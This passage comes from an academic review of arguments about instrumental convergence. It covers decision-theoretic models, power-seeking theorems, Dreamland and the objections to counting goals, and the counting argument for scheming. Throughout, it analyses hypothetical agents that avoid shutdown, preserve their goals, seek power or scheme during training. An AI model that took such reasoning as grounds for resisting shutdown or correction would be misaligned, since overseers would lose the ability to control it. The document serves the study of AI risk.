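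Gallow measures how much an act leaves to chance with the quantity

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent does A, and the sum runs over all worlds. It equals 1 if A leads to one world for certain, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds, and 1/√N for an even spread over N worlds. He proves that if the values are independent draws from one normal distribution, the probability that an act is best in a grand-world decision rises with ‖P_A‖, as long as the other acts stay the same. So the agent has a bias towards acts that leave less to chance.

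In a grand-world decision with n acts available, however, the agent chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 1/4 for three acts and 1/8 for four. The act has an even chance of having a higher expected utility than any single alternative. If it is already better than some of them, its expected utility is probably high, so its chance of being better than the next one is at least as good. Multiplying n − 1 factors of at least 1/2 gives the bound. The bound can't be raised without further assumptions, because an act that spreads its probability over an enormous number of worlds has an expected utility very close to μ whatever utilities are drawn, so it is best almost exactly when all n − 1 alternatives fall below μ.

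The bias against chance is hard to connect with Bostrom's list of convergent means. Gallow sees no general reason why gathering resources or developing technology should leave less to chance. An agent that improves its own mind might well leave more to chance, since it can't foresee what a cleverer version of itself would choose. If the agent is novel and disruptive, its survival might also make the future less predictable than its destruction would.

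He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either.

### Take or Wait

When an agent makes several choices in a row, its behaviour also depends on how it plans. A contingency plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might face. A resolute agent picks the best contingency plan at the start and sticks to it, even if another act would later have higher expected utility. A sophisticated agent works backwards, first predicting what it would choose at each later point and then making its present choice based on those predictions.

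Gallow illustrates the difference with a game for an agent that wants only paperclips. At stage 2, the agent can hand over one paperclip or refuse. A predictor who is never wrong has already studied the agent's program and given the agent 100 paperclips if they predicted it would hand one over. At stage 1, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. Gallow assumes that at each stage the agent picks the act it would be most pleased to learn it had picked.

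An agent that has heard the prediction would only lose a paperclip if it paid, so it refuses. The predictor will have foreseen this and given it nothing. An agent that has not heard the prediction would be pleased to learn that it pays, because this would mean it had received the 100 paperclips. A sophisticated agent therefore gives up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction, pays one more at stage 2, and ends up with 9. A resolute agent plans to keep the 90 and pay the one, follows the plan after hearing the prediction, and ends up with 99. An agent that can bind its later self to a plan behaves like a resolute agent.

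Gallow's example of option preservation is a simpler game, Take or Wait. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are ten prizes and the agent must take the tenth if it gets that far. It then has ten contingency plans, each certain to lead to a different world. If the values of the ten worlds come from the same distribution, each plan is equally likely to be the best. Only one plan takes the first prize, so the agent takes it with probability 1/10 and waits with probability 9/10. Shutdown had the same 1/10 probability in the hub example, because there the agent could either shut down or go on to one of nine end states.

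The 1/10 figure assumes that the agent's attitudes to the prizes are identically distributed. Under Gallow's three conditions alone, the probability of taking the first prize could be almost anywhere between 1/512 and 1/2. It is near the bottom if the agent's attitude to the first prize hardly varies between draws, because that prize is then best only when the other nine all fall below μ. It is near the top if the agent's attitude to the first prize varies widely and its attitudes to the rest hardly vary. It can't be above 1/2, because the first prize has to beat the second, which happens with probability 1/2.

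Resolute and sophisticated agents both tend to wait, but for different reasons. The resolute agent compares ten whole plans. Nine of them begin with waiting, though none of the nine is more likely to be chosen than the plan of taking the first prize at once. The sophisticated agent expects its later self to take the best of the remaining prizes, so it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. The first prize beats any one of them half the time, but beats all nine only one time in ten. The two agents behave identically in this game because the result of every plan is certain and the agent's desires stay the same. Gallow sees no reason to expect the bias towards more choices to be equally strong for both in general.

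A commenter on a draft of the paper objected that nearly all the best plans might begin with improving technology, even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred. Comparing complete plans therefore tells us little about first steps. Take or Wait is such a case, with waiting as the first step. Gallow replied that there are two opposing biases. More plans include a first step that opens up later choices, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He did not know which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example.

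Which bias is stronger depends on the decision. Suppose step A leads to a choice between two certain outcomes, and step B leads to a choice among three plans. If the three plans also have certain outcomes, step B is better with probability 3/5. But if each plan spreads its probability over a vast number of worlds, step B is better only when both of step A's outcomes are worth less than μ, which has a probability of about 1/4.

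### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

Of the items on Bostrom's list, Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible. Suppose an agent will later choose between prizes a and b, and can first change its desires to guarantee that it will choose a. If only the prize matters, the change makes no difference to an agent that already prefers a, but an agent that prefers b would lose the better prize. If the agent is equally likely to prefer either prize and settles ties by tossing a coin, it has a three in four chance of keeping its desires.

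In the grand-world version, the agent may also care whether its desires change. If it changes them, it gets *a* with its new desires. If it keeps them, it can choose between *a* and *b* with its old desires. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two times out of three, because keeping them gives it one more option, as in Take or Wait.

Some decisions have the opposite result. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button replaces this goal with the goal of pressing the right button as often as possible, and pressing the right one changes it back. The agent can't press the left button without giving up its goal.

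Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler make a more basic objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent can abandon a goal without violating means-rationality, because it hasn't yet failed to achieve the goal while it still has it, and it no longer needs to take any means to the goal after dropping it.

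The familiar "wide-scope" reading of the means-end rule gives some support to this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, this reading leaves open how an incoherent agent should become coherent. The agent can form an intention to take the means, give up the end, or stop believing that the means is necessary.

The natural reply is that an agent should protect its goal now because it will need the goal later. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. A critic on the forum LessWrong argues that she is irrational if she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and is rejecting something she knows is necessary for it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* answers what it calls the delay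 objection by saying that means-rationality normally forbids agents to deprive themselves of a means they will need, but makes an exception when the means is the goal itself.

The critic seems to have the stronger argument if we assume standard expected utility maximisation. Such an agent uses its current utility function to evaluate all of its possible futures, including those in which it will want something else. If Marian assigns a higher utility to a blue wall, and she loses nothing by pressing the button, pressing it has higher expected utility. To avoid this conclusion, an agent would need a different kind of goal, one whose frustration stops mattering to the agent once it no longer has the goal.

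The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. When discussing the paper, Southan said that its target was narrow and accepted that AI systems might keep their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. He also agreed that preserving a goal usually helps an agent achieve it. He claimed only that abandoning the goal is not necessarily irrational.

### Power as a set of reachable lotteries

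Tarsney avoids questions about changing goals by assuming that the agent is certain its utilities will stay the same. He works with finite decision trees, which branch wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. Each path through a tree ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice and may include choosing at random. Each strategy produces a lottery over the outcomes. An agent's power at a given point in the tree is the set of lotteries its strategies can produce from there.

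With three outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty of one outcome, and the centre an equal chance of all three. Because the agent can choose at random between strategies, its reachable lotteries form a shape without holes or dents, such as a smaller triangle. A utility function corresponds to a direction across the triangle, and the agent chooses a reachable lottery that lies farthest in that direction.

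A random agent in Tarsney's sense is an expected utility maximiser whose utility function is drawn from a probability distribution with three properties. Swapping the utilities of different outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is. Every region of the space of possible utility functions, however small, has some probability. Indifference between all outcomes has zero probability, since such an agent would have no goals. When two acts have equal expected utility, the random agent picks between them by chance.

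These conditions are looser than Gallow's in some respects. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent, and high values need not be as likely as low ones. But Tarsney requires the draw to treat all outcomes alike, while Gallow lets the spread of values differ between worlds.

Tarsney then distinguishes three grades of instrumental convergence. Suppose a random agent must choose between two positions, one of which has more power in some specified sense. That kind of power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the stronger position as the weaker one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the stronger one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the stronger one with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every draw that has the three properties. Tarsney defines four kinds of power.

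| Kind of power | What makes a position stronger | Highest grade it satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It gives access to every lottery that the weaker position does, and to others | Strict |
| Interiority | Its set surrounds the weaker position's set on all sides | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes in the weaker position's lotteries | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes in the weaker position's lotteries | Strict |

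If the stronger position offers every lottery the weaker one does, plus some extra ones, its best lottery is at least as good. When the agent's favorite lottery is available in both positions, the agent is indifferent and chooses between them at random. But because the weaker position's set of lotteries is convex, a straight line can separate it from any extra lottery. Some utility function therefore assigns that extra lottery a higher expected utility than anything in the weaker set, and so do all utility functions sufficiently close to it. A randomly drawn utility function has a positive probability of being in this group, so the agent is more likely to choose the stronger position than the weaker one.

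If interiority holds, an agent in the stronger position can take any lottery in the smaller set and shift its probabilities slightly in any direction. It can therefore improve on its favourite lottery in that set by moving a little probability from a bad outcome to a good one, so every agent that isn't completely indifferent prefers the stronger position. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might strengthen an agent in this way if they raised its chances of success at anything it might try.

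Both of these relations require one position to offer everything the other does. The two permuted relations compare the size of the sets regardless of which outcomes they make more likely, much as the theorems about optimal policies use relabelled copies. For permuted inclusion, a set and its relabelled copy are equally likely to contain the better lottery, because the draw is symmetric across outcomes. Adding lotteries to the copy can't make its best lottery worse, so the stronger position is at least as likely to be better.

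But an agent need not be more likely to choose the more powerful option. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives the outcomes o₁, o₂ and o₃ probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping o₁ and o₂ turns the upper lottery into the first lower one, and going down also offers a second, so going down counts as more powerful. But an agent goes up if it prefers o₁ to o₂ and down if it prefers o₂ to o₁, and these preferences are equally likely. Going down is therefore no more likely than going up, because the second lottery only helps agents that would have gone down without it.

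Permuted interiority excludes cases of this kind. Under this condition, a relabelled copy of the weaker position's set lies inside the stronger position's set, with room on every side. For half of the goals that rank the original and the copy differently, the copy is better, so the stronger position is better too. For some of the other goals, the original is only slightly better than the copy, and the space around the copy contains something better than either, so the stronger position is again better. Together, these two groups form a majority. The stronger position can't be better for every goal, because it might offer fine control over an outcome that a particular agent doesn't care about, while the weaker one makes that agent's favourite outcome nearly certain.

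These results also bear on the risks an agent would take. Suppose an agent can stay in a position worth 0.6 to it, or try to reach one worth 0.8 with a probability p of getting an outcome worth 0 instead. It should try if (1 − p) × 0.8 is more than 0.6, that is, if p is less than 1/4. Tarsney points out that if the second position is stronger in the sense of interiority, practically every random agent will accept some risk to reach it, although the amount depends on the agent's goals. If the second position is stronger only in the sense of inclusion, some agents will accept no risk at all.

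### Why no ranking by power is complete

Many pairs of positions stand in none of these four relations, since most acts rule out something that the alternatives leave open. Tarsney proves that, given only his three conditions on the draw, no single measure of power can rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent would prefer.

Suppose an agent must choose between two positions that affect which of three outcomes occurs. In the veto position, it can rule out one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In the boost position, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each. The agent's choice depends on how many of the outcomes would satisfy it.

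| Agent | Utilities of the three outcomes | Veto position | Boost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easily pleased agent only needs to avoid the one bad outcome, and a veto guarantees that. The hard-to-please agent wants the one good outcome to be as likely as possible, and a boost can make it more likely than a veto can.

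Because the outcomes can have these utilities in any order, a draw can treat all outcomes alike and still produce almost only easily pleased agents, or almost only hard-to-please ones. A random agent almost certainly chooses the veto under the first draw and the boost under the second, so no ranking that puts one option above the other holds for both draws.

One natural candidate for a complete ranking is the average, over all events, of the highest probability that the agent can give to each event. Tarsney mentions this measure as an example of what the proof rules out. An event is any set of outcomes, so three outcomes form eight events, including the empty set and the set of all three. The average is 0.6875 for the veto position and 0.65 for the boost position, so the measure ranks the veto higher, which is wrong for nearly every hard-to-please agent.

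For other agents, we can set the utility of the worst outcome to 0, the best to 1, and the middle one to m. The veto position is worth (1 + m)/2 and the boost position is worth (3 + m)/5, so the veto is better exactly when m is greater than 1/3. If the three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the middle one is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, so the agent chooses the veto with probability 2/3. Gallow's conditions would also favour the veto, because they make high and low values equally likely, so the middle outcome is at least as likely to be above the halfway point as below it. We can make a definite prediction here only if we assume more about the agent's goals than Tarsney does.

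### When absolute power is within reach

Incompleteness is less of a problem if one of the positions offers absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. The reachable set in the drawing is then the whole triangle, which includes every other possible set. An agent with absolute power can always get its favourite outcome, so no expected utility maximiser prefers any other position.

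How much an agent would risk for absolute power still depends on what it already has. The hard-to-please agent in the boost position has an expected utility of 3/5, so it would accept any risk below 40 per cent of an outcome worth 0. The easily pleased agent there has an expected utility of 4/5 and would accept any risk below 20 per cent. In the veto position, the easily pleased agent already has an expected utility of 1 and would accept no risk.

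Absolute power is an idealisation, but the expected utility an agent can achieve changes smoothly with the set of lotteries it can reach. If an agent can secure any outcome with 99 per cent probability, its position is worth at least 0.99 on a scale where its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most expected utility maximisers, unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it had very large downsides.

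He expects predictions to be much less successful in a world of many competing agents, like the present human world, where even the most powerful individuals can't come close to absolute power. Pursuing power there is also risky and tends to rule out things such as a quiet private life. His definitions don't imply that one agent's gain in power is another's loss, and he leaves that question for further work.

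### Survival and resources

Gallow and Tarsney agree that an agent with random goals tends to favour positions from which it can do more, at least if other things are equal. Both say the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth, and neither treats randomly drawn goals as evidence of what real AI systems will want. They disagree about whether survival and resources usually put an agent in a position to do more.

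Tarsney's case for survival is that a destroyed agent can only do nothing, and so has only one lottery. If it had survived, it could have produced the same lottery by doing nothing. Survival would then be stronger than destruction in the sense of inclusion, and usually in the sense of interiority too. A similar argument supports acquiring information, since an agent that gives up nothing to learn something can always ignore it and act as it would have done anyway. Tarsney considers the case for resources more tenuous, because it assumes that resources help with any goal.

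The argument about survival assumes that an idle machine and a destroyed one lead to the same outcomes. In a grand-world decision the outcomes always differ, because the machine exists in only one of them and the agent might care about that. Inclusion and interiority therefore can't hold between any two acts in a grand-world decision. The permuted relations can still hold, so an agent that has one certain future if it is destroyed and nine if it survives would be likely to choose survival. The calculation is the same as in Take or Wait, and Gallow does not dispute it.

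Gallow denies that acts which protect an agent generally leave it with more choices. A safe act may leave the agent with no further choices, while a dangerous one leads to many more if the agent lives. In that case, the bias towards acts that leave more choices favours the dangerous act. In a one-off choice between an act that protects the agent and one that doesn't, an agent with unknown goals is equally likely to choose either. Gallow makes a similar objection about resources. A robot that wants to deliver milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by stopping to gather resources, and he sees no reason to assume that such desires are rare among all possible desires.

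The disagreement is therefore partly about how much agents care about the way they get their results. Tarsney considers agents with preferences about their own actions, such as a strong dislike of seeking power. He grants that such agents would rule out absolute convergence, but adds that if we know nothing about an agent, a dislike of power is no more likely than a liking for it, so agents might still tend to seek power on balance. Gallow's draw gives such preferences as much weight as everything else the agent cares about. This seems excessive for a machine built to produce some distant result, which might care very little about how it does so. But even that machine loses time and takes risks when it gathers resources, and we can't work out how much time or risk from a draw over its goals.

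## Whether counting possible goals predicts behaviour

In the hub example, three-quarters of the ways to assign four different rewards favour staying on. If each assignment were equally likely to describe a real agent's goal, the agent would have a three-quarters chance of staying on, but the theorems give no reason to think they are equally likely. The fraction also depends on counting shutdown as one state and the alternatives as three. Critics have disputed both assumptions.

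### Dreamland

Thorstad starts from Turner and colleagues' main example, in which an agent can shut itself down or enter a room on the left or right. Once in a room, it can't leave. Thorstad replaces the off state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

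If Dreamland is large enough, its options include a relabelled copy of those in either room. Entering Dreamland, like entering a room, takes one step, so the theorem that covers every discount rate applies and now favours Dreamland over either room.

The hub example shows how strong this tendency can be. Suppose we replace the off state with m dream states, and the agent can stay in any of them forever. If all the permanent states have different rewards, a sufficiently patient agent enters a dream state whenever one of them has the highest reward. This happens in m/(m + 3) of the possible ways to assign the rewards, which is 25 per cent for one dream state, 75 per cent for nine, and 97 per cent for 97.

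Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger would be easy to fix. Developers who can't get an agent to accept shutdown could teach it about Dreamland instead, and it would go there. Thorstad argues that a threat supports claims about existential risk only if it is durable, meaning that people can't easily fix it.

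Alternatively, they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the dream states are and value them all about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this response. But if a large network of similar states attracts an agent no more than a single off state does, we can predict little about what the agent will do from the number of states, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown relied on that number.

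The second response seems right, and a small example shows what follows from it. Suppose a patient agent gets a reward of 1 in each of nine dream states, and 2, 3 and 4 in the states A, B and C behind the hub. It goes to C. There are 1,320 ways to assign these rewards to the twelve states, and three-quarters of them put the 4 in Dreamland. Only six give all nine dream states the same reward, and all six favour the hub. The theorem is still true, but every goal in its majority gives one way of counting sheep a much higher reward than another.

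The futures open to a surviving agent plausibly differ in ways relevant to many goals, while the dream states do not. A defender could reply with this point, but it is a claim about which goals are likely, and the theorems were meant to hold without such a claim.

### How many states is shutdown?

We can change the count without building Dreamland. We could describe the same off state as a million states that differ only in where a speck of dust has settled on the machine. Nearly every assignment of rewards would then favour shutdown, although the world would not have changed.

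Turner (2021), in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, argues that we aren't free to choose which Markov decision process (MDP) describes a task. When developers train a program, they decide how to encode its actions and its observations, which in Pac-Man might be game screens. These encodings and the rules of the game together determine what the states are and how each leads to the next. Saying that the red ghost stands for "5 googolplex" different game-over states is therefore a claim about the encoding, and in Pac-Man the claim is false. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to let the player die immediately.

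This is a good answer for a program with a fixed encoding, but one commenter objected that developers could choose a different encoding. Pac-Man could have just three states: the start, the ghost, and living happily ever after. Survival would then offer no more options than death. Turner replied that a prediction requires beliefs about which encodings developers will use and which goals they will assign under each, and that nothing subjective remains once those are settled. Turner thought it plausible that the encoding would make little difference in practice, but did not claim to have shown this.

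Another commenter, ofer, described a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog's contents, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. The possible futures form a tree that branches equally at every point, and if the rewards of different states are independent draws from one distribution, every state has the same POWER. Ofer found it absurd that adding a log that affects nothing else could stop instrumental convergence from applying.

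Turner agreed that most goals defined over the enlarged states would no longer favour any particular kind of action, because a goal can now reward any sequence of actions in the log. Turner also pointed out that the log would have to keep recording the agent's choices even after something had blown up the agent. Turner's main reply was that the goals people might want to give an AI are highly structured, so we should still expect instrumental convergence in practice, perhaps because simpler goals are more likely. If so, the prediction depends on an assumption about which goals are likely, since an unweighted count of goals over the enlarged states does not predict instrumental convergence.

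### What it means to promote a goal

The result of a count also depends on which actions we compare. Bostrom's argument implies that almost any goal would give a superintelligent agent a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that this follows only if acquiring them would promote almost any goal, and asks what it means to promote a goal.

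If promoting a goal means making it more likely than it would be under some baseline, a suitable baseline is surprisingly hard to find. If the baseline is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, even for a job applicant who will be hired only if they leave the university alone. The baseline could instead be the goal's probability just before the action. Suppose an academic is 88 per cent likely to publish regularly, 10 per cent likely to publish sporadically and 2 per cent likely not to publish at all, and that the chances of tenure in these cases are 95, 75 and 0.1 per cent respectively. The overall chance of tenure is about 91 per cent. Publishing sporadically would lower it to 75 per cent and so count as working against the goal, even though it is far better for tenure than publishing nothing.

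Sharadin's solution is to name the alternative every time. Doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal if the goal is more likely given the first than given the second. Some claims that sound alarming then turn out to be harmless. Cooking and eating people rather than poison would promote almost any goal a person might have, but others need to worry about that person only if he is likely to face that choice.

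Sharadin applies the same test to resources. Acquiring extreme amounts promotes almost any goal better than acquiring none, but this is dangerous only if the agent has no other options. It would also be dangerous if extreme amounts promoted almost any goal better than moderate amounts, but they don't. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

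Sharadin also considers a rival account, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. Counting one more grain of sand promotes the goal of counting every grain on a beach, but acquiring more energy does not, since energy is not part of the goal. Taken alone, this account seems too strict. Buying a plane ticket doesn't make the world more like one in which the traveller has arrived, but it is surely a sensible step. Sharadin notes that defenders of the account usually combine it with a probabilistic one.

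The harder cases are open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more resources always seem useful. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. Extreme resources may also be worth having but not worth pursuing, as in Gallow's example of becoming a billionaire, because trying to get them can fail in worse ways than trying to get moderate resources.

An expected utility maximiser already compares each action with all the others, so Sharadin's account does not change what such an agent would do. But the account helps show how little follows from a theorem that compares two actions. Even if staying on serves most goals better than being off, we would still not know whether seizing the power supply serves them better than continuing with the job.

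### An agent acts on its own values

Thorstad's second objection is that a fact about the permutations of an agent's goal isn't a fact about the agent. He imagines an agent in the two-room environment that values the off state at 3 and the start at 0. In the left room, it values the entrance at 0 and the other two states at 2 each. In the right room, it values the entrance at 0 and the other two states at 1 each. This agent shuts itself down because it values the off state most.

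Swapping the first value with the last gives (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), and a patient agent with these values enters the right room. Swapping the first value with the fourth instead gives (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1), which favours the left room. We can also count all the rearrangements for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward. In the left room, it can stay in either inner state or alternate between them, and in the right room it can stay in either inner state. Avoiding shutdown is strictly better in 72 per cent of the rearrangements and strictly worse in 19 per cent, and the rest are ties.

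The permutations don't change what the original agent does, so Thorstad suggests that they are probably meant as evidence about similar agents. On this reading, the original agent was lucky to end up with values that favour shutdown. With a slightly different design or training environment, it could easily have had one of the permuted goals, so if developers train many such agents, many of them will avoid shutdown. But Turner and colleagues do not model how an agent acquires its values, so their results cannot show that the original agent was lucky.

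Thorstad doubts that it was, and compares the agent to himself. If he sees an old lady at the side of the road, he values helping her across at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber who thinks that helping old ladies is terrible. Different parents, genes and schooling might have changed his values in many ways, but he doesn't find it plausible that they could easily have produced that swap. Suppose he could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500). Of the 24 permutations of these four values, 18 favour a crime. Adding more crimes to the list increases that proportion but does little to increase the chance that he would commit one.

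The example makes a convincing case that a proportion of permutations is not a probability. It is less reassuring about AI, because Thorstad's values leave a large margin for error. The value of robbery would have to rise by more than 101 points before he preferred it. But if the value of the off state fell from 3 to 1.9, a patient agent would enter the left room instead of shutting itself down. A small error in one value may be much more likely than a swap, and counting permutations doesn't measure how likely either is.

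Thorstad adds that a superintelligent agent would not need anything close to perfect training data or a perfect capacity for moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. This claim is about what agents learn in training, so counting possible goals can neither support nor refute it.

### A counting argument about arithmetic

A similar dispute concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training in order to gain power later. One argument for expecting it, which Carlsmith discusses in a report, is that a schemer could earn high reward with almost any long-term goal, whereas a non-schemer needs a fairly specific one. More possible models would therefore be schemers, so training would probably produce one.

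Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, but one that had only memorised its training data could do almost anything on them. They apply this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training data perfectly is 19,999 raised to the power of 99,999,008. The network learned to solve new problems even though the share of these functions that get at least half of the new problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute.

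Tom Goldstein and colleagues found networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. They found them by rewarding networks for poor performance on data held back from training. The networks' internal settings were often close to those of good networks. Ordinary training still avoids such networks, so it is not like a random draw from all the functions that fit the data.

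Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle only to variables that explain the others. Belrose and Pope argue that even this narrower version would not cover goals, because they see an AI's goals as descriptions of patterns in its behaviour.

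In the discussion under the essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. A simple function corresponds to more settings than a complicated one, so counting settings would lead us to expect networks to generalise, but most settings that do well in training might still produce unwanted goals. Another commenter asked what counting adds once we weight the possibilities by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

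The corrected argument avoids the absurd conclusion about arithmetic, but it requires an estimate of how many parameter settings lead to each kind of goal, and the commenters who defended the argument did not provide one.

### Ignorance, small risks and precise goals

One defence of counting is that we should treat all goals alike when we know nothing about them, though there is more than one way to do this. Turner and colleagues write that, without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power wherever the conditions of their theorems hold.

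*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. If we know nothing about how the chord was drawn, we have no reason to prefer any of these methods.

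A commenter replied that friendly goals will be rare under almost any reasonable way of counting, unless somebody builds very specific information into the count. The post's author answered that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, but it is not hard for a selection process to favour legs. The author conceded that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers train AI systems.

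AI could be a serious concern even if most systems would be safe. If each of 100 independently trained systems had a 1 per cent chance of acquiring a dangerous goal, the chance that at least one would is 63 per cent. But the theorems don't establish even the 1 per cent, since they would still hold if every real agent had a goal that favours shutdown. Carlsmith's looser version of the counting argument is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we can explain why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answer that the same could once have been said of memorisation, and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Rejecting the counting argument does not by itself justify such a low figure, but they also rely on evidence about which functions networks learn most easily.

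The theorems could still help measure how precisely developers must specify a goal. When the hub leads to k end states, one in k + 1 reward assignments favours shutdown, so narrowing the possibilities to those assignments takes log₂(k + 1) bits of information. This is 2 bits for three end states, under 7 for 99, and about 40 for a trillion. Forty bits is roughly the information in a random string of eight or nine letters, so an enormous number of alternatives does not by itself make a goal hard to specify.

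The difficulty is that developers want an agent both to do useful work and to accept shutdown when asked. If they give the off state the highest reward, a patient agent will switch itself off before doing any work. Turner and colleagues say that even designers who try may struggle to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that this claim needs an argument, and that without one the theorems show at most that designers should use some judgement.

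The addition network suggests how much a learning process can contribute beyond its training data. Its 992 training answers contained about 14,000 bits, while an arbitrary table of answers to all 100 million problems would take about 1.4 billion. The network did not need the missing bits because training favoured a pattern that also worked for new problems. Addition has a simple rule, but there may be no equally simple rule for when an agent should keep working and when it should let people switch it off.

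## Whether trained AI systems behave like the agents in the theorems

The theorems describe optimal policies, which nobody can train an agent to follow in a world as complicated as ours. They therefore matter for real AI systems only if something similar holds for agents that choose less well and acquire their goals through training. Later theory addresses part of this question. Researchers now study the rest by giving language models tools, telling them to stop, and watching what they do.

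### Agents that do not maximise

Turner and Tadepalli consider any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function, that determines the probability of each outcome. They call the procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if permuting the setting can redirect the agent from A to B. Their lower bound on the size of the majority depends on this property and doesn't require the agent to choose well. The table uses the simplified Pac-Man game again, with the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the deadly ghost, the cherry and the apple. For each agent, it counts the assignments under which the agent is more likely to survive than die, and those under which it is more likely to die.

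| How the agent picks an outcome | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Takes the worst | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks at random, with odds that rise exponentially with value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks at random among those worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Picks at random among all three | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

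The fourth agent is a satisficer, which settles for any option that is good enough. If the ghost is worth 0, only the two fruits are good enough, and the agent always survives. If the ghost is worth 5 or 10, as it is in four of the six assignments, the ghost and one fruit are good enough, and the agent walks into the ghost and dies half the time. The satisficer still counts as retargetable because no assignment makes death more likely than survival.

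Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options. If we swap the ghost's value with the cherry's, such an agent treats the cherry exactly as it treated the ghost before. So even an agent that seeks the worst outcome usually survives, because that outcome is a fruit in four cases out of six. The agent that always takes the ghost is not retargetable, because it ignores the values. Changing a utility function would likewise have no effect on a system that only imitated people.

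For any such agent, as for an optimal one, the majority of settings that favour B grows with the number of separate copies of A that fit into B. If n copies fit, at least n/(n + 1) of the settings without ties favour B.

All of this assumes an agent that can bring about whatever outcome it picks. As Turner and Tadepalli point out, driving to a randomly chosen destination is different from turning the steering wheel at random. They illustrate the role of skill with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Suppose the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end, with separate weights for keys, swords, torches and amulets. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, so no choice of weights can send it anywhere else. A better algorithm might stay in the first room because the reward gives a key more weight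 than a sword, and swapping those two weights would send it to find the sword.

From this they speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced methods will produce agents that tend to seek power in the real world. In 2022 they thought training an agent on an ordinary task was safe only because agents could not yet learn the complicated behaviour needed to keep running against their designers' wishes. They also say the results would not be worrying if the agent shared human interests, was not retargetable, or was retargetable only over its immediate actions and not over final outcomes.

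### What a reward does in training

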